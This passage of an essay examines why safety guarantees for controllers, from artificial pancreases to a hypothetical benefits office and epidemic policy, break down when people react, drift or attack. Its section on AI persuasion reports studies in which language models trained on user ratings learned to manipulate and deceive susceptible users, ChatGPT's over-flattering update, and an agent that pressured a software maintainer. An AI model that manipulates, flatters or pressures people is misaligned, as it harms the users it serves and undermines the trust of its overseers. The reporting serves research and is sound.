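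That seems right for a research tool, but a guarantee needs more. Engineers can use the glucose equations for a dose no patient has received, because they have reasons to think the body will still clear insulin and glucose will still be conserved. A model fitted only to past choices provides no such reasons, so users have to test how far from its data it remains accurate.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found that theories discovered in Centaur's simulated data can also hold for people. It suggests this worked because the task closely resembled experiments in the training data, participants got no feedback on their choices, and each choice was independent of the one before. For tasks further from the training data, the paper recommends turning to human participants. Dealing with a benefits office is not much like any of the 160 experiments in that data. Claimants also get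 feedback, such as when their payments stop, and how they respond to one letter depends on what happened after the last.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes giving a simulator a person's age, gender, nationality and questionnaire scores so that it can imitate that person. Such a simulated copy is often called a digital twin. Even this proposal requires researchers to keep checking the simulations against new human data. A digital twin of a household would also have to do better than the Fragile Families contestants, who had nearly 13,000 facts about each family.

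Centaur uses a language model from 2024, and better base models will probably make better simulators. But a simulator can score better on average and still predict rare behaviour badly. Suppose claimants do something disastrous once in 1,000 decisions, and a simulator estimates the chance at one in 10,000. This tenfold error worsens its average negative log-likelihood by only about 0.0014, roughly a hundredth of Centaur's lead over the specialised models, so developers could easily miss it.

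The simulator also does not give the verifier a usable set of possible behaviours to check. A language model assigns every answer some probability, however small, so the set of possible answers excludes nothing. To get a usable set, the modeller must leave out behaviour below some probability, and the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of small probabilities that the usual tests barely check.

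### What a large population averages out

Ammann hoped that the law of large numbers would make crowds easier to bound than individuals. A rumour can prevent this, as the example of the 800 invited households showed. But even without a dramatic event like that, a slight tendency for people to behave alike removes most of the benefit.

Suppose n people each vary with variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of their average is

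(σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If people are independent, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ². With σ = 1, the standard deviation of the average is:

| Number of people | If they are independent | If they are correlated at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.100 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice between any two neighbours. Yet it makes the average of 10,000 people as uncertain as the average of 99 independent people, and adding the rest of the office's two million households barely reduces that uncertainty. What remains comes from things that affect everyone together, such as the weather, a bus strike or a story on the evening news.

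Suppose the office invites 10,000 households and each has a 40% chance of coming, so it expects 4,000 visitors. The standard deviation is 49 visitors if the households decide independently, but 492 if the correlation between any two households' decisions is 0.01. To allow three standard deviations of spare capacity, the office needs room for about 150 extra visitors in the first case and almost 1,500 in the second.

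Three standard deviations may not be enough, because common shocks need not follow a bell curve. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known variance, the probability of landing at least k standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². To be 99% sure on this basis, the office has to allow for ten standard deviations. For correlated households, that means room for about 8,900 of the 10,000 it invited, so knowing the average helps it very little. The same inequality would require room for only about 4,500 if the households were independent.

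The office could estimate the correlation ρ from how much its daily totals vary. That would work well for bus strikes, which happen often enough to appear in the records. But ρ may be much higher in a crisis than in an ordinary month, and the records may contain no crisis. The law of large numbers therefore gives the office a good statistical guarantee against individual quirks, but the office needs some other source for a bound on the effect of common shocks.

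### How long a model stays accurate

An estimate can also be correct when the office makes it and wrong a few weeks later. In HeartSteps, a 2019 trial by Klasnja and colleagues, a phone app prompted people to be more active, and the effect of the prompts faded over weeks. People get used to messages and stop reading them. If the benefits office measured the effect of its reminder in the first fortnight and then relied on that estimate for a year, it would be using an estimate that was accurate only briefly.

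Only 8% of the programmes in the gym study had a measurable effect after their four weeks of encouragement ended. The others may still have had some effect, because each had only about 1,000 participants. Collins calculates that a group of this size could reliably reveal only differences of about 0.32 visits a week or more, which is close to the largest effect any programme had even while it was running. Still, the study gives little support to an office that wants to rely on a lasting change in habits.

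A cautious designer can deal with fading by assuming that a reminder's effect lies between zero and its value in the first trial. This works because the direction of the change is known. It is much harder to set limits for a change in society. A model of housing claims fitted to data from the ten years before 2020 would not have included a month in which governments closed most shops and restaurants and millions of people lost their income together. Such a month simultaneously affects how many people apply, how they apply, how quickly landlords evict and how many staff are well enough to work. A runtime monitor would detect the surge in claims within days, but it would not show how many more to expect or whether last month's other estimates were still usable.

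The body changes too. Mewes, Wäldchen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 women with type 1 diabetes who used open-source versions of the artificial pancreas (*Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*). Ten had to change the device's settings regularly because their need for insulin varied over the menstrual cycle. It rose by up to 35% after ovulation. At the start of menstruation, five women had to cut their dose by 10% to 30%, while four had to raise it by 10% to 20%. Pregnancy required constant adjustment, and the women's needs did not simply return to their old level afterwards.

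These are self-reports from a small group recruited through social media, and earlier laboratory studies disagree about whether the cycle changes insulin sensitivity. But if the reports are roughly right, a controller designed for a body that doesn't change would be wrong for part of every month. The devices did not correct for this on their own. Many of the women waited until their glucose had been high for a few days before raising the dose, because raising it too early could send their glucose dangerously low. Two entered carbohydrates they had not eaten to make the device give more insulin.

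Even so, this drift is much easier to include in a guarantee than a change in society. If a woman needs 35% more insulin, each unit is about 26% less effective. Singh and colleagues varied the body's parameters by up to 30% in their simulations, so a change of this size would fall within the range they tried. Their proof, however, would need the range to be set in advance for each patient. The change also tends to recur. Mewes and colleagues cite a pilot study of four women whose glucose patterns differed from each other's but stayed consistent over several cycles in each woman. A patient can therefore learn her own range in a few months from her sensor, which takes about 8,000 readings each cycle.

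The office gets some of its information nearly as quickly. If far fewer households respond to an invitation than the model allows, the office will see this in the daily count of visitors by the end of the week. Other effects take much longer to appear. If the specification limits how many tenants are evicted within a year of a decision, the office has to wait a year to count them. If tenants' behaviour changed just after the office fitted its model, the office would make a year's decisions with the wrong model before it had the complete figures.

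## Whether people change their behaviour in response to the controller

The controller itself can also change people's behaviour, and this includes medical devices. Two women, for example, told Mewes and colleagues that they entered food they had not eaten. One had found that changing her device's settings didn't give her enough insulin, so she added some "fake carbs" to make the algorithm dose more aggressively.

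Most of these devices calculate a mealtime dose from the carbohydrate the user enters. If the setting is one unit of insulin per 10 grams, an invented snack of 20 grams adds two units. The extra insulin may be what the user needs, but a proof that assumes the entered meals are real no longer applies to her, and her records contain food she never ate. A designer who used such records to learn which meals are likely would learn the wrong set. Another woman recorded the first day of her period in a field meant for the age of her insulin, which could mislead anyone who analysed that field later.

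The user reacts to the controller but her metabolism does not, so the glucose equations still hold. Designers can also remove the entry that users falsify. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* names one current system, the iLet Bionic Pancreas, that needs only a rough description of each meal instead of a carbohydrate count. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes open-source algorithms that respond to unexpected rises in glucose even when the user has not announced a meal. A meal is again just an outside disturbance when users make no meal entries, as in the design of Singh and colleagues.

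A benefits office has to ask claimants about their circumstances, so it can't remove its forms. Its rules can also change the circumstances themselves, such as how many hours people work and whom they live with.

### Policies that change the pattern they rely on

Economists faced this problem when governments began using statistical models to choose policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such models describe how people behaved under past policies. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships the model describes. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

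Suppose that unemployment in some country follows this rule, in percentages:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years people have expected inflation of 2%. In the occasional year when it reached 6%, firms found that prices were rising faster than wages and hired more workers, so unemployment fell from 5% to 3%. A central bank with records of inflation and unemployment, but not of expectations, might build a model that fits the past perfectly and conclude that it can keep unemployment at 3% by keeping inflation at 6%. Once it tries, workers and employers come to expect 6% inflation and build it into wages. Unemployment returns to 5%, and inflation is still 6%.

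Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, had made a similar observation in 1975 about attempts to control the British money supply. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The link between inflation and unemployment in the example is such a regularity. Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb, but Lucas explained why these regularities break down. He suggested that modellers look for quantities that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and derive behaviour from those.

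That remedy requires a mechanistic model of society. In the example, the full equation would still have worked for the bank under the new policy, provided the bank also knew how people form their expectations. Economists agree much less about that than physiologists do about insulin.

### Public forecasts that come true

A public forecaster is a simple case of a controller that affects people, because its only action is to publish a number. Even when people react to the forecast, a correct one exists if their reaction is continuous and the outcome stays within fixed bounds. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* showed this in 1954, after some economists had argued that such reactions made all public forecasts of human behaviour unreliable.

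Suppose the benefits office publishes a forecast p of the number of visitors next Tuesday, and people avoid the office when they expect a crowd. The number who come is

R(p) = 900 − 0.8p

If the office forecasts 200 visitors, 740 come, and if it forecasts 800, only 260 come. People's responses make both forecasts wrong, but if the office forecasts 500, exactly 500 people come.

Some forecast will come true for any continuous R, provided all possible outcomes lie between two values, a and b. If the office publishes the lowest value, a, the outcome can't be lower, so R(a) − a is zero or more. If it publishes the highest value, b, the outcome can't be higher, so R(b) − b is zero or less. Because R is continuous, R(x) − x must be zero for some x from a to b, and a forecast of x comes true. For several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea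 to more dimensions.

If people's response to a forecast is discontinuous, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if everyone comes when the forecast is below 500 and nobody comes when it is 500 or more, every forecast is wrong. There may also be several correct forecasts. If a bank's customers withdraw their money when they expect others to, a forecast that 2% of them will withdraw and a forecast that 90% will withdraw could each prove accurate, but the second would ruin the bank.

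The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but the office has to know R to calculate it. An office that doesn't know R might publish a number, see how many people come, and adjust.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Developers of machine learning systems often work this way. They train a model, use it, collect new data and train it again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when the process settles down. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people know of, or are subject to, decisions based on that model. This is a probabilistic relative of the set 𝒟(π) in the sceptics' argument. At each round, the developer chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss, or prediction error, on the data that the previous model produced:

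θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), where z is a random draw from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. The theorem uses three numbers:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by a distance d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one into the other.
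- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss, taken with respect to θ, can change when either θ or the data change.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as θ moves. A large γ gives the loss a sharp minimum, so a small change in the data can't move the best model far.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. Changing the model by d changes the data by at most εd, and this changes the next model by at most εβd/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each change is smaller than the last. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting rate:

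distance from the stable point after t rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ × distance at the start

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if the data respond too strongly to changes in the model (ε ≥ γ/β), or if the loss is not both smooth and strongly convex.

For a worked case, suppose that θ is the office's forecast in hundreds of visitors, and that the number who come is

y = 10 + bθ

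Each week the office sets θ to the last y. This is retraining with the loss (y − θ)²/2, for which β and γ are both 1. The sensitivity ε is the absolute value of b, so the theorem requires b to be between −1 and 1.

| Response | Successive forecasts, starting from 5 | Stable point |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 5, 12.5, 16.25, 18.125, 19.06, ... | 20 |
| b = −1.5 | 5, 2.5, 6.25, 0.625, 9.06, ... | 4 |

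When b is 0.5, a forecast of more visitors attracts more visitors, perhaps because people take a crowd as a sign that there is money to claim. The forecasts settle at 20, or 2,000 visitors. When b is −1.5, people overreact by staying away, and each forecast is further from the stable point than the one before. A real office can't have fewer than zero visitors, so its visitor count would end up alternating between 0 and 1,000.

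Suppose the office has room for 600 people. In the first row, retraining leads to a perfectly accurate forecast of a crowd more than three times the office's capacity. In the second, the stable point of 400 visitors is safe, but retraining never reaches it. The theorem concerns prediction error and does not refer to a safety specification. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A stable model of this kind can accurately predict defaults that it helped to cause. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, any stable point is close to the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces, but that loss is still only the bank's prediction error.

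Failure to converge is easier to fix. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. With b = −1.5, for example, the office can use the average of the last two counts as its forecast once it has two. Its forecasts are then 5, 2.5, 4.375, 4.84, 3.09 and 4.05, and they slowly settle at 4.

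*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers cases in which part of the data doesn't depend on the model. If that part is always at least a share α, the condition weakens to

ε < γ / ((1 − α)β)

With ε at 1.5 in the office example, retraining would converge if more than a third of the data came from people who ignore the forecast. However, the stable point can move when those people's behaviour changes for other reasons, so retraining has to continue.

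A small trial can also make the feedback look weaker than it will be. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) suggests treating ε for a traffic forecasting app as proportional to the number of people who use it. If the same holds for the office, a trial with a tenth of the households would reduce b from −1.5 to −0.15. Retraining would settle within a few weeks in the trial, but not once every household received the forecast.

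All of this assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however often the office deploys it. But people may learn from experience, or lose interest as the exercise app's users did when its prompts stopped having much effect. The solution that retraining is meant to reach would then keep changing.

### Statistical bounds under feedback

*Performative Risk Control* (2025) gives a method for adjusting a prediction system so that its expected loss stays below a chosen level after people have reacted to it, with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of observations. This is closer to what a regulator would want than a proof of convergence or stability. However, it bounds only the average loss, so it would still allow a few very bad outcomes if the others were good enough.

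*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds a limit to such guarantees. Conformal prediction uses past cases to build a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It usually works without knowledge of the underlying distribution, provided the new case comes from the same process as the old ones. If the office used it to predict how long an appeal will take, the set might be 20 to 45 days.

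If people react to the prediction, the requirement fails, because the new cases come from a different process. The paper's goal is therefore sets that are valid once the model and the population have reached a stable point. L is the sensitivity of the population to the model. If L is 1 or more, any procedure with a finite amount of data will, for some population with that sensitivity, either miss its 90% target or give a set that contains every possible answer. Such a set is a vacuous guarantee, since "the appeal will take some number of days" is always true. An office that knew more about its claimants than their sensitivity might still do better, because the result only rules out a guarantee that holds for every population with that sensitivity.

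Safety at a stable point may also not be enough. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models a population that changes gradually in response to decisions, and it seeks the decision with the best results after the population has settled. But a safety specification also has to hold before then. In the example where averaging led the office to a safe 400 visitors, the second forecast of 250 drew 625 people, more than the building could hold.

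### An attempt to guarantee the course of an epidemic

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the control engineers Ames, Molnár and colleagues (2020) took a method much like the one used for glucose and applied it to whole populations. In *Safety-Critical Control of Active Interventions for COVID-19 Mitigation*, they used *control barrier functions*, a way of keeping a system inside a safe region, to derive policies that they described as formally guaranteeing a cap on infections, or on hospital patients and deaths.

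Their simplest world model divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who have it, and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −(k/N)·(1 − u)·S·I

dI/dt = (k/N)·(1 − u)·S·I − r·I

dR/dt = r·I

Here k is the transmission rate without any intervention, r is the recovery rate, and u is the strength of the intervention, which ranges from 0, where people live as they did before the pandemic, to 1, where nobody infects anyone else.

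Let Iₘₐₓ be the largest acceptable number of infections, and let h = Iₘₐₓ − I be the remaining margin. Ames and colleagues require that

dh/dt ≥ −αh, for some positive α

The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to its size, so it can't shrink at all once it reaches zero. Any policy that meets this condition keeps infections at or below the cap for all time, provided they start there. With α set equal to r, the weakest intervention that meets it is

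u = max{ 0, 1 − (r/k)·(N/S)·(Iₘₐₓ/I) }

When this u is above zero, substituting it into the second equation gives

dI/dt = r·(Iₘₐₓ − I)

Infections grow more slowly as they approach the cap and stop growing when they reach it. The guarantee that glucose stays below 180 mg/dL is based on the same kind of argument.

The model also allowed for late information. It fitted the recorded case numbers best with a delay of about ten days, so the policy uses a prediction of the current state, and the guarantee holds only if that prediction is accurate. Ames and colleagues fitted a more detailed version, which adds hospital patients and deaths, to US data up to 5 May 2020, and it predicted the next 25 days well. The simple model also predicted a large summer peak if the country relaxed its precautions at a steady rate, and such a peak occurred.

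People's behaviour enters the model through u. For an artificial pancreas, the corresponding quantity is the pump rate, which the device sets directly. A government can't set u directly, but it can close schools or order people to stay at home, and u is the reduction in transmission that results from what people decide to do. The theorem assumes that the population does what the formula requires.

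Suppose each case would infect 2.5 others in a fully susceptible population, 90% of people are still susceptible, and the cap is 200,000 infections. At the cap, the formula sets a reduction in transmission of about 56%. If people achieve only 80% of the reduction the government asks for, infections pass the cap, the formula sets a larger reduction, and infections level off at about 291,000 as long as 90% of people remain susceptible. If people achieve less than about 56% of the reduction, infections keep growing even when the government asks for a complete end to transmission, which is the most the formula can set.

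Ames and colleagues measured past values of u using data on how much Americans moved around, assuming that u was zero at the start of March 2020. This worked reasonably well in the spring, but over the summer the mobility data no longer reflected the easing of precautions. Ames and colleagues explain that masks and social distancing had become important, so people could reduce transmission without staying at home. The same amount of movement therefore no longer corresponded to the same value of u as it had a few months earlier.

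The data also left the size of the relevant population, N, uncertain. The simple model fitted well with N anywhere from 7.5 million to 330 million, partly because many infections went unrecorded and not every susceptible person was exposed. With N at 7.5 million, the model predicted that the US could lift all restrictions by mid-July. How long the policy has to stay in force is roughly proportional to N, so with N at 330 million it would have to last about 44 times as long if the same share of people were susceptible. Ames and colleagues present the simple model as an illustration and recommend more detailed ones for prediction.

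*Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics* (Samadi, 2026) adds safety margins for uncertain epidemic parameters and measurement errors in a network of connected places. One version uses fixed margins, and another varies them with the level of infection, since errors matter more when there are few cases. In simulations, the ordinary barrier method kept infections below their limits when uncertainty was low, and the robust versions provided guarantees under higher uncertainty. These margins could also cover imperfect compliance if someone could establish how far compliance might fall. People may help by becoming more careful on their own when infections rise, but they may also relax when they hear that the government has infections under control.

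The mathematics transferred from the body to a population, but the guarantee did not cover how people responded to a government's orders.

### AI systems that change people's opinions

An AI system that talks to people can influence them without changing any rule. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence in 18,978 conversations across four experiments. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

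| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems, in the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

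Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They wrote 294 words per message on average, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to messages of about human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. A limit on length and speed could therefore be a useful guarantee about the system's actions, and software can easily enforce it. But the limited system still moved opinions by almost ten points, so the limit would reduce the influence without removing it.

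The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again after 5 to 10 months. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Participants had volunteered for paid conversations, and the AI systems had instructions to persuade them, which a chatbot in a benefits office would not have. The experiments therefore show what such systems can do, but are weaker evidence of what they do in ordinary use. But many people talk to chatbots every week, so the effect of one conversation may not disappear before the next.

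User complaints would be a poor runtime monitor for this kind of influence. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

Training a system on its users' approval can also teach it to influence them, even if its developers didn't intend that. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive ratings from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate or deceive them. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with the rest, which could easily go unnoticed in an average over all users.

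A milder version occurred in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI system became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly. If the analysis in *Epistemic Traps* is right, better rewards for honesty may not be enough to stop the flattery.

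Retraining on such ratings could lead to a stable point that is unsafe. The system gives people answers they approve of, which makes them more confident in their views, and they rate the system highly. For example, claimants might give the benefits office's chatbot high ratings for telling them their appeals are sure to succeed.

### When a known response can go into the model

Defenders of outcome guarantees can correctly reply that people's reactions are part of the plant, and that a designer who knows them can include them in the world model. In the epidemic example, a government that knew people would achieve 80% of what it asked for could put a cap of 137,500 into the formula, and infections would level off at 200,000. The central bank could include expected inflation in its model. Perdomo and colleagues show that when people adapt to a decision rule by weighing known costs against known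 benefits, the institution can in principle choose the rule that works best after they have adapted. In game theory, this is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best choice for a player who moves first and knows how the other will respond. But although their simulation of loan applicants started from real data, they had to assume how the applicants would respond.

An office can measure how people respond to its rules if it has already used similar ones, people have had time to react, and their reaction hasn't changed since. These conditions are easier to meet for small, repeated decisions, such as how many appointments to offer on a Tuesday, than for a new benefit or a chatbot that has just reached two million households.

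The office can partly avoid this problem by changing its rules in small steps. If it knows a bound on ε and changes its rules by only a small distance d, people's behaviour can't move further than εd from what the office has just observed. This gives the office something close to the missing set 𝒟(π) without having to predict the new behaviour exactly. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) develops a related method for retraining. Each round uses a set of distributions around the one the current model produced, and selects the model with the lowest worst-case risk across that set. The paper also gives conditions under which this process converges.

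The difficulty is that ε bounds the average size of the shift, so it doesn't limit how much a single day can change. Suppose the office receives 450 visitors on an ordinary day and knows that a planned change in its opening hours can shift the distribution of daily visitors by at most 40, in earth mover's distance. The average will then be at most 490, below the limit of 600. But the same bound allows either 40 more visitors every day or 800 more on one day in 20, which would bring that day's total to 1,250.

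## What happens when people or other agents try to defeat the system

A strategic adversary studies the rules to find a case that the guarantee leaves out, and then makes that case happen. Ordinary claimants also react to the rules, as when a household hears about the benefits office's new opening hours and comes on a busier day, but they aren't trying to break them. If a proof assumes that no more than 600 people will visit on one day, ordinary claimants will exceed that number only through bad luck or a rumour, but someone with a grudge can exceed it deliberately by hiring a crowd.

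Average failure rates are a poor guide when someone is trying to defeat the system. Suppose a flaw in the office's payment software makes it approve any claim in which the landlord's name contains a certain rare character, without checking the tenancy. One genuine claim in a million has such a name. If the office tests the software on 100,000 randomly chosen claims, it has a 90% chance of missing the flaw. In normal use, two million households making one claim each would produce about two unchecked payments. But a fraudster who knows about the character can put it in every claim, and the software will approve them all.

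A statistical guarantee assumes that cases come from a particular distribution, but a fraudster can choose cases that make the system fail. Even if the system fails only once in a million cases under that distribution, the fraudster could still succeed every time. A worst-case guarantee is better here because it covers every case in a stated set, so the fraudster has to find a case outside that set or make one of the proof's assumptions false.

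### False readings from a glucose sensor

Medical devices have adversaries too. In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026) built a rig to test attacks too dangerous to try on patients. Pumps mixed a glucose solution to match a virtual patient's glucose level, and the solution flowed past a real commercial sensor. An open-source dosing algorithm used the sensor's readings to choose insulin doses, and the simulation then computed their effect on the virtual patient's glucose.

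For the attack, the researchers wrote a phone app that replaced the sensor's readings with higher ones, so the algorithm gave more insulin than it did without the attack. The average gap between the readings and the true glucose level rose from 3.6% to 18.8%. At times the attack lapsed and true readings got through, which made the reported level jump about. Sensors typically shut down when their readings change so abnormally, but this one kept working.

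The experiment used only one virtual patient and three runs per condition, and Bird and colleagues describe dangerously low glucose as a possible consequence but did not measure it. Still, it shows that an algorithm can work exactly as designed and give the wrong dose. The theorem of Singh and colleagues would be just as vulnerable. If a patient's true glucose is 80 mg/dL and the sensor reports 180, their controller will command as much insulin action as it can, when even a little extra insulin could take the patient below 70. The proof would still be correct, but the false reading would violate its assumption about sensor errors.

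Engineers can do a lot about this attack. Bird and colleagues recommend secure communication, hardware protections, and software that looks for suspicious readings. The manufacturer can block unauthorized apps from overwriting a sensor's readings without making the device less useful to the patient, because the sensor has to send readings out but doesn't need to let those apps change them.

A benefits office can't close the routes its adversaries use. It has to accept evidence from strangers, because often only the claimant knows that an employer has cut their hours. A digital signature can show which landlord sent a letter, but a landlord can sign a false letter. Case officers have to be open to persuasion so that an eligible person with an unusual problem can explain it. Ministers have to listen to groups that want the rules changed, including those that would profit. The attacker who emptied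 Beanstalk used its voting procedure, which also had to stay open. An AI system can apply pressure through such routes too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that an agent under test had pressured the maintainer of a real software project, who refused to comply.

### Limits on what an adversary can do

A designer can't prove anything about an adversary without ruling out some of its possible actions. One way is to bound the adversary's capabilities, and another is to model which of the available attacks it will choose.

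Cryptographic security relies on a limit to attackers' capabilities. A common type of encryption uses a secret key of 128 bits, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. The designer doesn't need to know who the attackers are or what they want, only that they have less computing power than such a machine. The argument also assumes that there is no faster way to break the encryption than trying every key. Nobody has proved this for the ciphers in everyday use, but decades of failed attempts to find a faster way are good evidence. The argument doesn't cover an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing the key.

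Omohundro wants similar protection for software, hardware and infrastructure. He accepts that testing gives valid probabilistic bounds when a system's use resembles its tests. But attackers look for unusual cases, such as inputs that contain strange characters or are too long for the memory set aside for them. Finding these cases used to take rare skills, which he expected AI systems to make widely available. He therefore argues for proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of adversaries. A verifier can divide the attacker's possible actions into regions, discard those it can show are safe, and keep dividing the rest.

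This argument is strong when applied to software, where a verifier can reason about every possible input of up to 1,000 characters without listing them. Omohundro also suggests encoding engineers' existing design rules, such as those for bridges, so that a computer can check designs against them. A critic replied that those rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that a malicious designer could follow them all and still build one that collapses. Omohundro agrees that current practice wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. Somebody would have to write better rules before a proof of compliance would help much.

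A class of human adversaries could be defined by limits on their money, time or false identities. Suppose the office wants to withstand any fraudster with up to 100 false identities. It pays each new claimant at most £700 a month and stops paying after two months unless the claimant has attended a meeting in person. The fraudster can then take at most £140,000 before the meetings, however clever the scheme. The meetings also make the limit of 100 easier to justify, because the fraudster would have to find 100 people to attend. But they also make claiming harder for people who are ill or live far away.

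Nobody can calculate a similar limit for persuasion. The average effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured understate the danger, because an adversary can choose which case officer to approach and try another if that one refuses. Cryptographers can use a longer key when computers get faster, but the office has no comparable way to make its staff harder to persuade.

An approval rule can limit what a persuaded officer can do. If any payment above £2,000 needs the approval of two officers chosen at random, persuading only one is not enough to get the payment approved. This rule holds however persuasive the adversary is.

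### Patrols that an attacker can watch

Security games are a good test of the alternative, which is to model what adversaries will choose. A defender with too few guards to protect every target commits to a random schedule. An attacker watches long enough to learn how often each target has a guard, then chooses one to attack. Los Angeles International Airport has used software based on these games to plan its security.

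Suppose the benefits office has one fraud team, which can spend each day checking either landlords or tenants. A landlord who invents a tenant costs the office £10,000 if the team is checking tenants that day. A tenant who hides income costs it £5,000 if the team is checking landlords. If the team catches a fraud, the office loses nothing. Let p be the probability that the team checks landlords on any given day. The expected losses, in thousands of pounds, are

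landlord fraud: 10(1 − p)

tenant fraud: 5p

Checking landlords more often reduces the expected loss from landlord fraud but increases the loss from tenant fraud. The *maximin* schedule makes the larger of the two losses as small as possible, which happens when they are equal:

10(1 − p) = 5p, so p = 2/3

The expected loss is then £3,333 whichever fraud the attacker chooses, whether the attacker is greedy, careless or only trying to hurt the office.

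The guarantee applies only to an average over the office's own random choices, so a landlord fraud can still cost £10,000 on a day when the team is checking tenants. It also requires the day's choice to stay secret, which a bribed clerk could prevent, and the office to have listed every kind of fraud. If there is a third kind that the team never checks, an attacker can use it every time.

An office that knows what attackers want can try to use that knowledge to reduce its losses. Suppose landlord fraud and tenant fraud each earn the attacker £6,000 if they succeed and cost £6,000 in fines if they fail. A perfectly rational attacker who wants only money will choose whichever fraud the office checks less often. If the office checks landlords on 51% of days, this attacker will choose tenant fraud, and the office will lose only £2,550 on average. But if the attacker makes a mistake and tries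 landlord fraud, the office's expected loss is £4,900.

A *quantal response* model allows for such mistakes. It assumes that people usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones, especially when the difference is small:

probability of attacking target i = exp(λUᵢ) / (sum of exp(λUₖ) over all targets k)

Uᵢ is the attacker's expected gain from target i. If λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always making the best choice. Researchers estimate λ from records of what people have done.

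Another method, MATCH, limits how much the defender can lose from each mistake the attacker makes, without modeling how often people make mistakes. If the attacker chooses something other than the best target, the defender's extra loss is at most β times what the attacker gives up. Setting β to zero gives the same worst-case protection as maximin, and a very large β gives the schedule for a perfectly rational attacker.

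The table shows expected losses, in thousands of pounds, for the fraud team's four schedules. The last column uses a λ of 0.76, estimated in one of the experiments below.

| Schedule | Days spent checking landlords | Loss if landlord fraud | Loss if tenant fraud | Loss if attackers follow the quantal response model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational attacker | 51% | 4.90 | 2.55 | 3.62 |
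| MATCH, with β = 1 | 56.4% | 4.36 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| Fitted quantal response | 59% | 4.10 | 2.95 | 3.14 |
| Maximin | 66.7% | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker does worst against an attacker who makes mistakes. At 51% the two frauds pay almost equally well, so nearly half the time this attacker chooses the one that is worse for the office. The fitted schedule loses about 6% less than maximin if the model is right, but 23% more against someone who wants to damage the office and doesn't care about profit.

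### Experiments with human attackers

Researchers have compared these approaches using an online game in which people play the attacker. Most versions have eight gates and three guards. Players see the probability that each gate is guarded and the points they would win or lose there, then choose one gate to open. They earn more money for scoring more points.

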